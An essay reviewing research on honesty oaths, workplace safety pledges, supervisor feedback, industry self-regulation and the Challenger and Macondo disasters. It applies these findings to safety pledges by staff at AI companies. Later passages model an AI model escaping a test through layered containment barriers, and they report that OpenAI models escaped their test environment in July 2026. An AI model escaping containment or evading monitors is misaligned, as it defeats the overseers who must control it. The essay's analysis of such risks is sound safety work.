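For several years the best-known advice in this field was to have people sign forms at the top. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people filled in a form more honestly if they signed a declaration of truthfulness before entering their figures rather than after. The idea was that signing first would remind people to be honest before they were tempted to lie. Their paper included two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field study of 13,488 car-insurance customers. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 26,100 miles, compared with about 23,700 for those who signed at the bottom, which suggested that they were hiding less. Governments in several countries spent time and money putting the advice into practice.

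*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six experiments, with 5,794 people in total, that failed to find the effect. The original paper's five authors were all co-authors. Five of the experiments used new tasks, such as rolling dice or solving anagrams. The sixth repeated the first of the original laboratory studies with 1,235 people, compared with about 30 per group in the original. The original laboratory effects on claimed performance were 1.05 and 0.53 standard deviations. The new effects ranged from a 0.05 reduction in cheating to a 0.11 increase, and none differed reliably from zero. The results were no different between signing on paper and on a screen, or between students and online workers.

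Kristal and colleagues also re-examined the insurance data. Before anyone signed, the cars of customers in the sign-at-the-bottom group had already been driven an average of 75,000 miles, compared with 59,700 in the other group. Random assignment of more than 13,000 people would almost never produce a gap that large, and they wrote that the randomisation might have failed or never taken place. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, as Nina Mazar, one of its authors, records on Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where researchers comment on their joint papers.

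This history discredits a claim about where to put a signature, but it does not show that signing has no effect. Kristal and colleagues say they make no claim about oaths or honour codes in general. They mention two experiments in which people who signed at the end of a form were no more honest than people who didn't sign at all. That isn't surprising, because the signers had already written down their answers before they signed.

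The other famous finding came from a 2008 experiment on moral reminders, in which Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked participants to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. Everyone then worked on puzzles and reported their own scores for money. Those who had recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average, an effect of 0.48 standard deviations.

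In 2018 a team led by Bruno Verschuere and Ewout Meijer repeated the experiment in 19 laboratories with 4,674 people, according to Medical Xpress (2018). The *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* found that, across all the laboratories, people claimed very slightly more puzzles after the moral reminder. The margin of error ran from 0.09 fewer puzzles to 0.31 more, so even the largest reduction in that range is a small fraction of the original experiment's 1.45.

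Some pledges, such as a vague oath to work for the good of humanity, do little more than remind people of ethics, as does a list of principles on an office wall. The failed replication gives no reason to expect either to change what engineers do. The more successful oaths in the tax game differed from the Ten Commandments in that people made a promise about the specific task they were doing. Zickfeld and colleagues cite earlier work in which oaths outperformed moral reminders, but they say this still needs systematic testing.

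Mazar and Ariely worked on both of the failed findings and also co-wrote the large oath study, so it is reasonable to question that study too. But the team registered its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, published the data, and had more than 900 people in every group. The main effect is also modest, which makes it easier to believe than an effect of a full standard deviation from a few dozen students.

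### Software developers and a code of ethics

The experiment whose participants most resemble AI staff is by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US with at least five years' experience. All imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that this backbone was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

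Participants then worked through 11 dilemmas, several of them taken from questions that programmers had posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's pollution only during official tests. Another was whether to copy company data onto a personal hard drive to keep working at home. Participants chose between two actions or said that they were unsure.

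The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the 11 dilemmas. The result was the same when the researchers limited the code group to students who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment tested whether a particular code adds anything to such a statement. Some dilemmas also left little room for improvement. In one, only 6 of the 56 professionals in the comparison group would have copied the data, compared with 5 of the 49 who saw the code. The groups were also small. A study would need about 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, in a single comparison, a drop in bad choices from 31% to 19%, the reduction seen with the best oath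 in the tax game. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have shown an effect.

The experiment measured what developers said they would do in an imaginary job, which may differ from what they do in a real one. It therefore doesn't show that the ACM code has made no difference to how developers work. Most importantly, no participant promised to follow the code.

Earlier experiments on codes in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues list several in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and others that found no significant effect. They also describe a 1996 study by Susan Harrington, which found that codes did little to prevent information-systems employees from misusing computers, and that the employees' tendency to deny responsibility mattered more.

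A personal promise might have an advantage over a code here, because it is harder to deny responsibility for something you have put your name to. The tax game offers a little support for this. One of its oaths, which began by stating that honest reporting was the signer's own responsibility, raised compliance by 8.6 points when people typed it out but by only 0.6 when they ticked a box.

McNamara and colleagues also asked students whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the nineteen who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had been willing to write the cheating software, while students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. Knowing the story may not explain the difference, because people who follow such news may be more careful to begin with. But a pledge could easily include a real example of what each promise is meant to prevent, and the researchers suggest that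 ethics training for developers should try something similar.

### Bankers who have to swear

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories or online. The best evidence from people doing their actual jobs comes from the Netherlands. Loonen and Rutgers recount that after the financial crisis, the Dutch Parliament decided that all 250,000 employees in the financial sector must take an oath from January 2015. This "banker's oath" is not a safety pledge in the sense used here, because the law requires it and bankers who break it can face disciplinary action.

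Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent professional auditors to ask 201 Dutch financial advisers for advice in a situation where the bank's interests conflicted with the customer's. According to the study's registration, *Moral nudges and financial advice*, some auditors mentioned the banker's oath before they asked, some mentioned an ethical principle unrelated to the oath, and some mentioned neither. Advisers were less likely to put the bank first when the auditor referred directly to the oath. Weitzel and Kirchler (2021) noted in an earlier version of the paper that the effect was smaller than Dutch regulators had predicted.

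The experiment shows that a reminder from a customer affected advisers who had sworn the oath, perhaps years before. It can't show whether swearing the oath had made them more honest, because every adviser had sworn it. The disciplinary rules may explain part of the reminder's effect, since an adviser who hears a customer mention the oath may wonder whether a complaint will follow.

The finding is still encouraging for public pledges at AI companies, because colleagues who know what an evaluator has promised can remind them of it as a deadline approaches. Unlike the Dutch bankers' oath, an AI pledge would not carry the threat of discipline, so a colleague's reminder would probably have less effect than a customer's does in a Dutch bank.

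### From a two-minute game to a job at an AI company

The tax game included a test of how quickly an oath's effect fades. Half of the people in the oath groups made their promise just before they reported their income, and the other half made it before the number-sorting task, which lasted two minutes at most. People who made no promise declared 82.3% of their income. Those who promised just before reporting declared 87.4%, or 5.1 points more, and those who promised before the sorting task declared 85.0%, or 2.7 points more.

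Zickfeld and colleagues considered this difference too small to matter much in practice, but it made them question how long the effects of an oath last. The oath that named the income report appeared to lose less of its effect over the delay than the plain one, but the study found no reliable evidence that wordings differed in this way. An AI safety pledge might have to work eight months after somebody signs it. Field studies in hazardous workplaces are better suited to detecting lasting effects.

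An evaluator could avoid the delay by repeating the promise each time it applies. For example, they could begin every test report by typing, "I ran every test in the plan, and I have left no results out of this report." This promise would be specific, come directly before the temptation, and concern something the evaluator controls, as the oaths in the tax game did. Of the ways to use a personal promise at an AI company, this is probably the one these experiments support best.

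A company could also require everyone to make the pledge, which would turn it into a formal control. This would reach careless evaluators who would never volunteer, but the pledge might be less effective. Zickfeld and colleagues treat voluntary commitment as an important feature of successful oaths, and people may resent a promise their employer wrote for them.

The size of the benefit also depends on who signs. Nearly everyone in these experiments accepted the oath when a researcher offered it, so the results describe its effect on a fairly ordinary mix of honest and dishonest people. Careful people are the most likely to sign an AI pledge, and they have less room to improve. In the tax game, oaths reduced cheating more among men than among women, apparently because women cheated less to start with.

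The low stakes are another reason for caution. The average participant owed about 17p in tax, and nobody in these experiments risked a salary or a career by keeping a promise, as an evaluator at an AI company might. The experiments therefore can't show that employees would keep a promise if a manager directly ordered them to break it. The effect might be larger in some cases, though, because people may take a promise more seriously when lives could depend on it.

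How much a change in individual honesty reduces danger depends on how common lapses are. Suppose ten evaluators each write one part of a safety assessment, and a single false entry would let a dangerous model through. If each had a 31.3% chance of making a false entry, the rate of dishonesty in the tax game without an oath, the chance of at least one would be 98%. The best oath would lower each person's chance to 18.5%, but the overall chance would still be 87%. If professional evaluators each had only a 1% chance of a lapse, the same proportional improvement would reduce the overall chance from 9.6% to about 5.8%. An oath of this strength could therefore be useful in a team that is already careful but make little difference where cheating is common.

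All of that assumes an honest report determines the outcome, as it did in the games. At an AI company, managers can release the model despite such a report, and experiments on individuals don't show whether a group of signers would persuade them to wait.

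## Evidence from hazardous workplaces

Employers in dangerous industries have asked workers to sign safety promises since at least the 1980s. These workers have more at stake than players in a laboratory game, because they could be injured if they break a promise or lose their job for keeping it. Field studies also follow people for months rather than minutes. However, employers who want fewer injuries rarely try a promise by itself, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

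### Promises to wear a seat belt

E. Scott Geller, a psychologist at Virginia Tech, ran many of these studies with colleagues, starting when many American drivers still didn't wear seat belts. Their main tool was a card on which drivers promised to buckle up. *The buckle-up promise card* (Geller and Lehman, 1991) recommended it for large campaigns.

In a campaign the team described in 1989, students and staff at a large university promised to wear their seat belts for a semester, and each signed card entered them in weekly prize draws. Boyce and Geller (2001) report in *Encouraging College Students to Support Pro-Environment Behavior* that signers' belt use rose 50% and stayed up for as long as a year after the campaign. (A 50% rise could mean going from 20% of trips to 30%, or from 60% to 90%.) That persistence is encouraging, since the tax game in the large oath experiment could only test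 a delay of two minutes. But people chose whether to sign, and the campaign combined the promise with prizes, so it can't show how much the promise contributed.

In a 1988 programme for 155 American state employees, staff signed a promise to wear seat belts and had a dashboard sticker as a reminder. Belt use doubled and held for months, according to the summary in Behaviorist Book Club's *Promoting safety belt use among state employees*. This evidence has a similar problem, because the sticker might have achieved much of the increase without the promise.

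Boyce and Geller tried to separate the effect of promises from that of rewards, although they studied students doing a much safer task. They asked 41 students to hand out thank-you cards to people who had helped somebody or done something for the environment. After three weeks, they randomly divided the students into four groups. One group carried on as before. The other three were invited to promise in writing to hand out at least five cards a week for five weeks. One of these groups got nothing for signing, another got a T-shirt and a travel mug immediately, and the third would get the same gifts only if they kept the promise.

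The promise without a gift produced no significant change. Students who received gifts for signing averaged 5.1 cards in the first three weeks and 28.3 in the next five, more than the 25 they had promised. Those who had to earn the gifts went from 3.7 to 15.9. After the researchers announced that the scheme was over, the averages fell to 5.3 and 1.0, respectively.

Only four of the eleven students in the group without gifts signed, so the group's average mostly describes people who had promised nothing and is weak evidence against promises. Across all the groups, signers returned 3.0 cards a week and non-signers 0.5. But students who liked the scheme were probably more willing to sign, which would make this comparison overstate the promise's effect. The experiment shows that gifts get people to sign, since 93% did so when they received the gifts immediately, but it provides little evidence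 about the effect of signing by itself.

The second experiment compared two large psychology classes. One class got raffle tickets for promising to hand out at least two cards, and the other got a ticket for every card delivered. Rewarding deliveries produced more cards in total, but rewarding promises got more students to hand out at least one. An AI developer would often prefer wider participation, because if any engineer can switch off a monitoring check, it is more useful for nearly everyone to be fairly careful than for a few people to be extremely careful.

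Having a say in the goal may also help. In a 1997 study, Timothy Ludwig and Geller tried to get pizza delivery drivers to stop fully at junctions. Some drivers helped choose their group's target, while others were given one by managers. Both groups saw their results posted at work, and both stopped more often. Only the drivers who had helped choose the target also started using their turn signals and seat belts more, although the target covered neither. This spread of good behaviour to other habits is the reverse of moral licensing. But the study involved few stores, and all the drivers got feedback as well as a goal, so it doesn't show what a commitment would do without feedback.

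All of these promises were also easy to keep. Fastening a seat belt takes two seconds, protects the driver, and doesn't inconvenience any manager. An evaluator who holds up a release to finish a test, however, delays colleagues' work to protect strangers.

### Changing the supervisor instead

Workers often neglect precautions that could save their lives. Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, explain this by timing. Working safely is immediately slower or less comfortable, while the benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, which nobody notices. Workers who take shortcuts without getting hurt learn that shortcuts are fine. Zohar and Luria argue that supervisors can counter this because their approval or criticism also comes immediately.

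Researchers tested the idea on 556 workers and 49 supervisors at an oil refinery, a plant making pasta and baked goods, and a dairy plant. They visited twice a week, each time giving a short form to workers in half of the work groups. The form asked whether they had dealt with their supervisor in the previous two hours and, if so, whether the subject was output, quality or safety. Every two weeks for three months, each supervisor learned what share of these exchanges had concerned safety. The supervisors' manager received figures for the whole section, told each supervisor how they compared with the others, and agreed a new target with them. Meanwhile, observers counted unsafe acts on the shop floor.

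| Workplace | Exchanges about safety, before | Exchanges about safety, four months after the feedback ended | Unsafe acts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery, refining section | 35% | 70% | near zero |
| Refinery, canning section | 25% | 65% | near zero |
| Baked goods plant | 54% | 68% | near zero |
| Dairy plant | 15% | nearly 50% | nearly 30% |

Unsafe acts initially made up about 20% of observations in the refining section, 30% in the canning section and 16% at the baked goods plant. The refinery's results are especially interesting because none of its managers' earlier programmes aimed at workers had produced a lasting change.

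None of the three plants had a comparison group. Zohar and Luria point to strong correlations between supervisors' conversations and workers' behaviour, but any two things that change steadily over the same months will be correlated. Workers also knew that observers were watching them, although the observers discarded their first two weeks of data to let people get used to it. An earlier study by Zohar, published in 2002, is better evidence because it compared 18 groups whose supervisors got feedback with 18 whose supervisors didn't. In the groups with feedback, the share of exchanges about safety rose from 9% to an average of 58% and minor injuries fell significantly, while the other groups didn't change.

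Workers at the dairy plant improved least at keeping doors closed, which required those with carts or forklifts to stop twice at every doorway, many times a day. Talking about safety worked less well where safe behaviour took longer, and employees at an AI developer are probably most tempted to skip the precautions that take longest.

Roy Duff and colleagues in Manchester got similar results on British building sites in the 1990s. They used site-wide goals and posted scores for matters such as scaffolding and tidiness, and found large improvements. The method appeared to work better where site managers were committed to it. Like Zohar's studies, this work didn't test personal pledges, so it can't show that a pledge would have done worse than goals and feedback.

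Evidence from hazardous workplaces suggests that workers respond to what their immediate boss cares about. *Multilevel model of safety climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) reports that a company's safety climate, meaning its employees' shared sense of how much safety matters, influenced behaviour entirely through the climate in each work group. If that holds at AI companies, a chief executive's speech about safety will have little effect on a team whose leader only asks when the training run will finish. A pledge signed by the team leader might then do more than the same pledge signed by several engineers, particularly if it commits the leader to ask about monitoring as well.

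The researchers showed senior managers that output hadn't suffered, which must have made it easier to win their support, but this part of the method might not transfer to AI developers. A test that delays a release by two weeks is a loss to the company, and its managers would have to accept that loss.

### Having the right to stop work and not using it

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17. Petroleum News reported from the government's investigation that Transocean, which owned the rig, had a stop-work policy. The crew therefore had formal authority to stop work, which an AI engineer who signs a pledge usually lacks.

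The investigators' final report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, quoted by The Journalist's Resource, lists the crew's failure to stop work "after encountering multiple hazards and warnings" as a contributing cause. The Department of the Interior's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* identifies the central cause as the failure of a cement barrier that should have sealed the well. PBS's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Report Fingers BP's Safety Lapses* reports that the investigators also blamed BP for decisions that saved money or time without allowing for what might go wrong.

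People can stop a dangerous job only if they recognise the danger. On the afternoon and evening of the Macondo explosion, the crew tested whether the well was sealed by lowering the pressure inside it and watching for signs that oil or gas was pushing in. The pressure in the drill pipe differed from the pressure in a second pipe, the kill line. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) concludes that heavy fluid had probably plugged the kill line. It also finds evidence of confirmation bias, in that the crew expected the well to be sealed and persuaded themselves that it was.

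The Transocean crew had little help in seeing the danger. Government investigators found no evidence that BP had fully evaluated the operation's continuing risks or told the crew about them. Some Transocean staff had already questioned whether the crew was ready to spot hazards without help. BP and Transocean had also changed the plan for closing the well several times without first assessing what each change might do, and no single change gave the crew an obvious point at which to object.

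The companies' incentives also gave workers little reason to stop a job. The CSB distinguishes personal safety, which means avoiding injuries such as falls, from process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks. It found that BP's policies emphasised production and personal safety, that employees' performance plans contained no measures of process safety, and that Transocean's bonuses gave process safety too little weight. A worker who stopped the job risked causing a visible delay over a false alarm, and even if the stop prevented a disaster, nobody could have proved that one was coming.

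Some people dispute whether it is fair to say the crew failed. Offshore Engineer's *Macondo report draws mixed response* reports that Transocean took "strong exception" to criticism of the drill crew, nine of whom died. The Chemical Safety Board later concluded that crew members did what made sense to them at the time, given the company's practices and their own experience, according to ISHN's *CSB offshore risk management regulatory oversight still inadequate in Gulf*. The crew could have stopped but had reasons not to, so the criticism and the board's account can both be true. The board's account is more useful for preventing another disaster, because a new crew with the same information and incentives would probably do the same thing.

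Fear of punishment can also keep workers quiet. After the Macondo disaster, federal rules gave everyone working offshore the authority to stop work without fear of reprisal. CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) judged the protection from retaliation inadequate and also considered how that authority affects workers' own liability. Workers who have the right to stop a dangerous job can be blamed afterwards for not using it, as workers were in the official report on Macondo.

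In November 2017 the board voted 3–1 to withdraw its recommendations on worker participation and retaliation, as Barab (2017) reported in *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations*. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017) accepted that the offshore regulator had no power to extend whistleblower protection, because the law on offshore drilling contained no such protection. CSB's *Final Statement on Reconsidering R15*, which favoured keeping the recommendation on retaliation, argued that the board could add that the government should ask Congress for the power. Workers kept a formal right to stop work, but with weaker protection than the board had once thought necessary.

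A personal pledge would have done little to stop a crew that believed the well was sealed. It might have done more if it had named a trigger, such as "If two readings disagree and nobody can explain why, I will stop until somebody can." Crew members could then have acted on the unexplained disagreement alone, without first concluding that the well was about to blow out. An AI evaluator could make the same promise about test results. The oath experiments also give some reason to prefer promises that name a specific act.

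### When engineers object and managers go ahead

On 27 January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built its booster rockets, argued against launching in the cold. They feared that low temperatures would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Thiokol at first advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch.

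NASA managers challenged that advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it. During the break a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had backed the engineers, but he changed his position, and Thiokol recommended a launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so another manager signed it in Utah. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

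McDonald's refusal is an example of the replacement problem. He was senior enough to sign for the company, but so was someone else, who signed instead and faxed the approval. A refusal pledge would have added nothing in McDonald's case, because he refused without one. The other engineers had no authority to sign, so they could not have withheld approval as he did.

A pledge had its best chance of making a difference with Lund. He agreed with the engineers at first, his approval mattered, and he gave way under pressure from people he worked with. If he had publicly promised months earlier never to approve a launch outside the temperatures at which the boosters had flown, changing his mind would have meant breaking his word in front of his own engineers. This might not have been enough, since the executives could have overruled him. But his case suggests that campaigners should care less about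 how many people sign than about whether those with approval power do, especially those who might waver.

A disclosure pledge could have helped in another way. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the president, found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it. An engineer who had promised to take unresolved objections to the top would have had a clear duty to call those officials, though nobody knows whether they would have listened. A pledge couldn't have helped in this way at Macondo, because there was no such objection to pass on.

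### Promises by chemical companies

The chemical industry has long experience with promises that carry no penalties, though companies rather than individuals made them. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole industry worsened. In October 1989 the main American trade association for chemical manufacturers, which had about 180 members, created a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

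The codes required companies to organise certain activities but did not set the results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose its own target and could satisfy the wording by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

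King and Lenox used data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. After it began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so they urged caution about claiming that membership did harm. They were more confident that it had brought no improvement.

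They suggest that membership helped dirtier companies hide their poor records. A company that had joined looked much like the cleanest members, and after an accident it could cite its membership as evidence that it had taken care. They also acknowledge more innocent explanations. For instance, members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, and so looked dirtier than they were.

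The result gives reason to doubt the usual assumption that the most careful people sign. Careful people may well be the first to sign a pledge that brings only trouble. But a pledge that makes signers look responsible, when nobody checks what they do next, also appeals to people with something to hide. An AI engineer whose logs outsiders can't see could gain a good reputation this way, and so could a whole company.

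A reputation for safety can benefit companies even if their conduct stays the same. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to others after the industry set up a self-regulatory body. This protection may also reduce the outside pressure that would have made the companies safer. A widely publicised staff pledge at an AI company could have the same effect if regulators took it as proof that somebody was dealing with the problem.

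Responsible Care looks better when the measure is accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that participation prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. Because companies chose whether to join, they used differences in how hard regulators were pressing companies about pollution, which affected that choice. This method works only if the pressure didn't also make plants safer directly. I expect it sometimes did, because a company under scrutiny for leaks has a good reason to fix its pipes, which can also prevent accidents.

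The study's other method, which compared members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The true effect may be closer to this figure, which would still mean fewer people hurt.

The programme seems to have reduced accidents more than pollution, which the company's own interests could explain. An explosion destroys the company's plant and kills its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Unenforced promises may work mostly where the signer already has a reason to do what was promised and needs some help organising it. An AI developer has such a reason to protect a valuable model from theft. As with pollution, it has less reason to delay a profitable release to spare the public a small risk of catastrophe.

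Many people conclude that voluntary programmes need outside checks. King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that successful ones rely on outside pressure and impartial evaluation. The nuclear industry's programme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, was backed by a government regulator that could shut down plants, and King and Lenox cite earlier research describing it as highly successful.

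But checks alone may not be enough. In 2005 Responsible Care began to require third-party certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 member and non-member facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Certification may still have had an effect too small to detect. Unlike a nuclear regulator, though, a certifier who finds a fault usually can't order a shutdown.

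### Whether behaviour programmes blame the wrong people

The seat-belt cards belong to a wider approach called behaviour-based safety. Its practitioners pick a few visible habits, count how often workers follow them, and use goals, feedback and rewards to raise the count. American trade unions have long objected that this treats workplace hazards as faults in workers' behaviour. If somebody slips on an oily floor, the programme records that they weren't watching their step or that a colleague hadn't mopped, and nobody fixes the leaking pump. Workers who expect to be blamed may also stop reporting injuries, which makes the programme look successful.

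Safety engineers have a related objection, based on a ranking called the hierarchy of controls. The best way to deal with a hazard is to remove it, and the next best is to replace it with something less dangerous. The third best is an engineering control, such as a guard over a blade, which works whether or not anybody is paying attention. Rules, training and warnings rank lower because people have to remember and obey them, and protective equipment ranks last. A personal promise belongs with rules and training.

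The same ranking applies to an AI test. Suppose a developer worries that a model will attack other companies' computers during the test. It could run the test on machines with no connection to the outside world, which comes close to removing that hazard. It could use a less capable model. It could make the software reject any request for network access until two people approve it. Or it could ask engineers to promise not to grant more access than the test needs. The promise is by far the cheapest option, which is a good reason to make it, but managers may also see that as a reason not to adopt the other measures.

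Zohar and Luria cite a 1996 review by Krispin and Hantula that found strong effects for most behaviour programmes. They also report an estimate that about 40% of work accidents involve a failure to use employer-provided protective gear. Better engineering can't help much when workers don't wear the harnesses they are given. People also have to install machine guards, maintain them and resist the temptation to remove them.

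Another argument for watching what people do is that it can reveal problems with the workplace. The dairy workers propped doors open because closing them made it hard to do their jobs. A manager who learned this could keep reminding everyone to close the doors or buy automatic ones. Similarly, if ten careful engineers keep switching off the same monitoring check, the check probably raises too many false alarms, and somebody should fix it.

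I think this defence is right about good programmes, but it depends on managers looking for the cause. Zohar and Luria are sympathetic to behavioural methods, but even they say that worker-level programmes tend to focus on simple, visible habits and miss the subtler practices that can lead to disasters. This is partly why they prefer to work through supervisors.

A signed pledge adds to the risk that an employee is wrongly blamed for an incident. The company could produce an engineer's promise never to disable a check and not mention the deadline that led the engineer to disable it. Staff who draft a pledge can partly protect themselves by including what they need in order to keep it. For instance, they could promise to review every log and to tell the safety committee whenever the schedule leaves too little time. Those reports would show where the company's scheduling makes the pledge hard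 to keep.

### Slips and system failures

Most of the successes in this field involve lapses that one person can both commit and correct, such as a driver forgetting a seat belt or a worker leaving earplugs out. These lapses happen often enough for an observer to count them, and people can get feedback within days. Changing individual behaviour reduces the harm fairly directly, since each additional driver who buckles up is safer whatever the others do.

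The Macondo blowout and the Challenger disaster were system failures, in which many people made decisions that seemed defensible to them but combined badly. Such disasters are too rare for a company to learn from counting its own, and the counts it does keep, such as injuries, can be misleading. A rig can go for years without a serious injury while its managers become steadily more careless about blowouts.

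Deadlines can weaken several protections at once. Suppose an AI developer relies on three barriers to contain a model during a test: an isolated network, an automatic monitor, and a person who reviews the logs. In an ordinary test, each barrier has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, so all three fail in 0.1% of ordinary tests. One test in ten is rushed, and then each barrier has a 50% chance of failing, still independently, so all three fail in 12.5% of rushed tests. Overall, the model escapes in about 1.3% of tests, and more than nine out of ten escapes happen in rushed tests.

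A pledge might halve the failures in log review. If it did so only on ordinary days, escapes would fall by about 3%. If it also did so during rushes, they would fall by half. If managers stopped rushing tests, escapes would fall by more than 90%. A pledge therefore matters most under time pressure, which seat-belt studies don't involve. Even then, the managers who set the schedule may be able to prevent more escapes than everyone who signs the pledge.

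AI incidents seem more like the Macondo blowout than a worker's failure to fasten a belt. OpenAI's models could escape their test environment in July 2026 only because there was a way out and the company's other protections failed to stop them in time. Both conditions depend on how the company designs its tests, which models it runs in them and how closely it monitors the tests. The comparison is tentative, because there have been few such incidents and outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

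Slips still matter in AI work, and one can do far more damage there than on a factory floor, where a worker who leaves out an earplug harms one ear. An engineer who types the wrong network setting may let a capable model reach thousands of computers. But if a company's safety depends on nobody ever making that mistake, its system has already failed. Software that checks the setting would be more reliable than any promise to be careful.

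Software is less help with the kind of judgement that failed at Macondo. Somebody has to decide to spend another hour on an odd log entry when everyone expects the test to pass and wants to go home. An evaluator could usefully promise never to close an anomaly they can't explain, but whether they can keep that promise depends a good deal on how their manager responds when they ask for more time.

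## Scientists and technologists who pledged to refuse work

Some scientists and technologists have pledged to refuse work altogether, rather than to do it carefully. Four of these efforts are documented well enough to compare the pledge with what followed. American physicists boycotted missile defence funding in the 1980s. US technology workers pledged in 2016 not to build a registry of Muslims. AI researchers and companies pledged in 2018 to have no part in lethal autonomous weapons, and from 2024 biologists called off attempts to create a new kind of bacterium.

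### The physicists' boycott of "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a search for a shield that would make nuclear missiles useless. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Two years later its officials began offering research money to universities, and academics at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Thomsen, 2018) reproduces the full text. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to join them. They argued that no system could reliably protect the population, that a partial one would speed up the arms race, and that researchers who took part would lend their universities' names to the programme.

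The pledge was unusually clear, because researchers know who is paying them. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed it, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed.

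That is a large part of academic physics, but academic physicists did only some of the work. Simon Worden, an SDI official, told Physics Today that very little of the programme's research was basic research, and its chief scientist, James Ionson, said most signers worked in unrelated fields. Both men had an obvious motive to play down the boycott, but much of the work did take place in companies and national laboratories, where the pledge did not circulate. Scientists there signed a petition asking Congress to limit the programme. Physics Today explained that laboratory staff had little control over where their money came from, so for some of them a pledge would have been close to a promise to resign.

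Richard Ruquist was one of the few insiders who quit, leaving a large SDI contractor in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme in public. He wrote that the decision had profoundly affected his family and career, and that he might be the first person to leave the defence establishment to speak out. Staff at an AI company are in a position closer to Ruquist's than to a professor's. Professors who turned down SDI money kept their jobs and could look for other grants, but an AI engineer has one employer, which also chooses the projects.

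Some professors and students gave up even less. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, a set of ethics cases, asks whether it is misleading to forswear SDI money if you never meant to apply for any. Its example is a new graduate student whose adviser already has a National Science Foundation grant. But signing carried some risk. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told senators that he wasn't keen to see department money go to people who openly rejected its aims, even for basic research. A physicist who signed could therefore have lost military funding unrelated to missile defence.

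The boycott did not leave the SDI office short of researchers. Academics had sent close to 2,000 applications by August 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*. The office told the Los Angeles Times that it received 3,000 more proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only 10% of them. If so, the office could have spent its whole budget even if nine out of ten of those applicants had joined the boycott, although it would have had no choice of projects. Lisbeth Gronlund, one of the organisers, conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work. Some were at Cornell, where the pledge began. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes an electrical engineer there who saw SDI simply as a way to pay for his research on semiconductor crystals.

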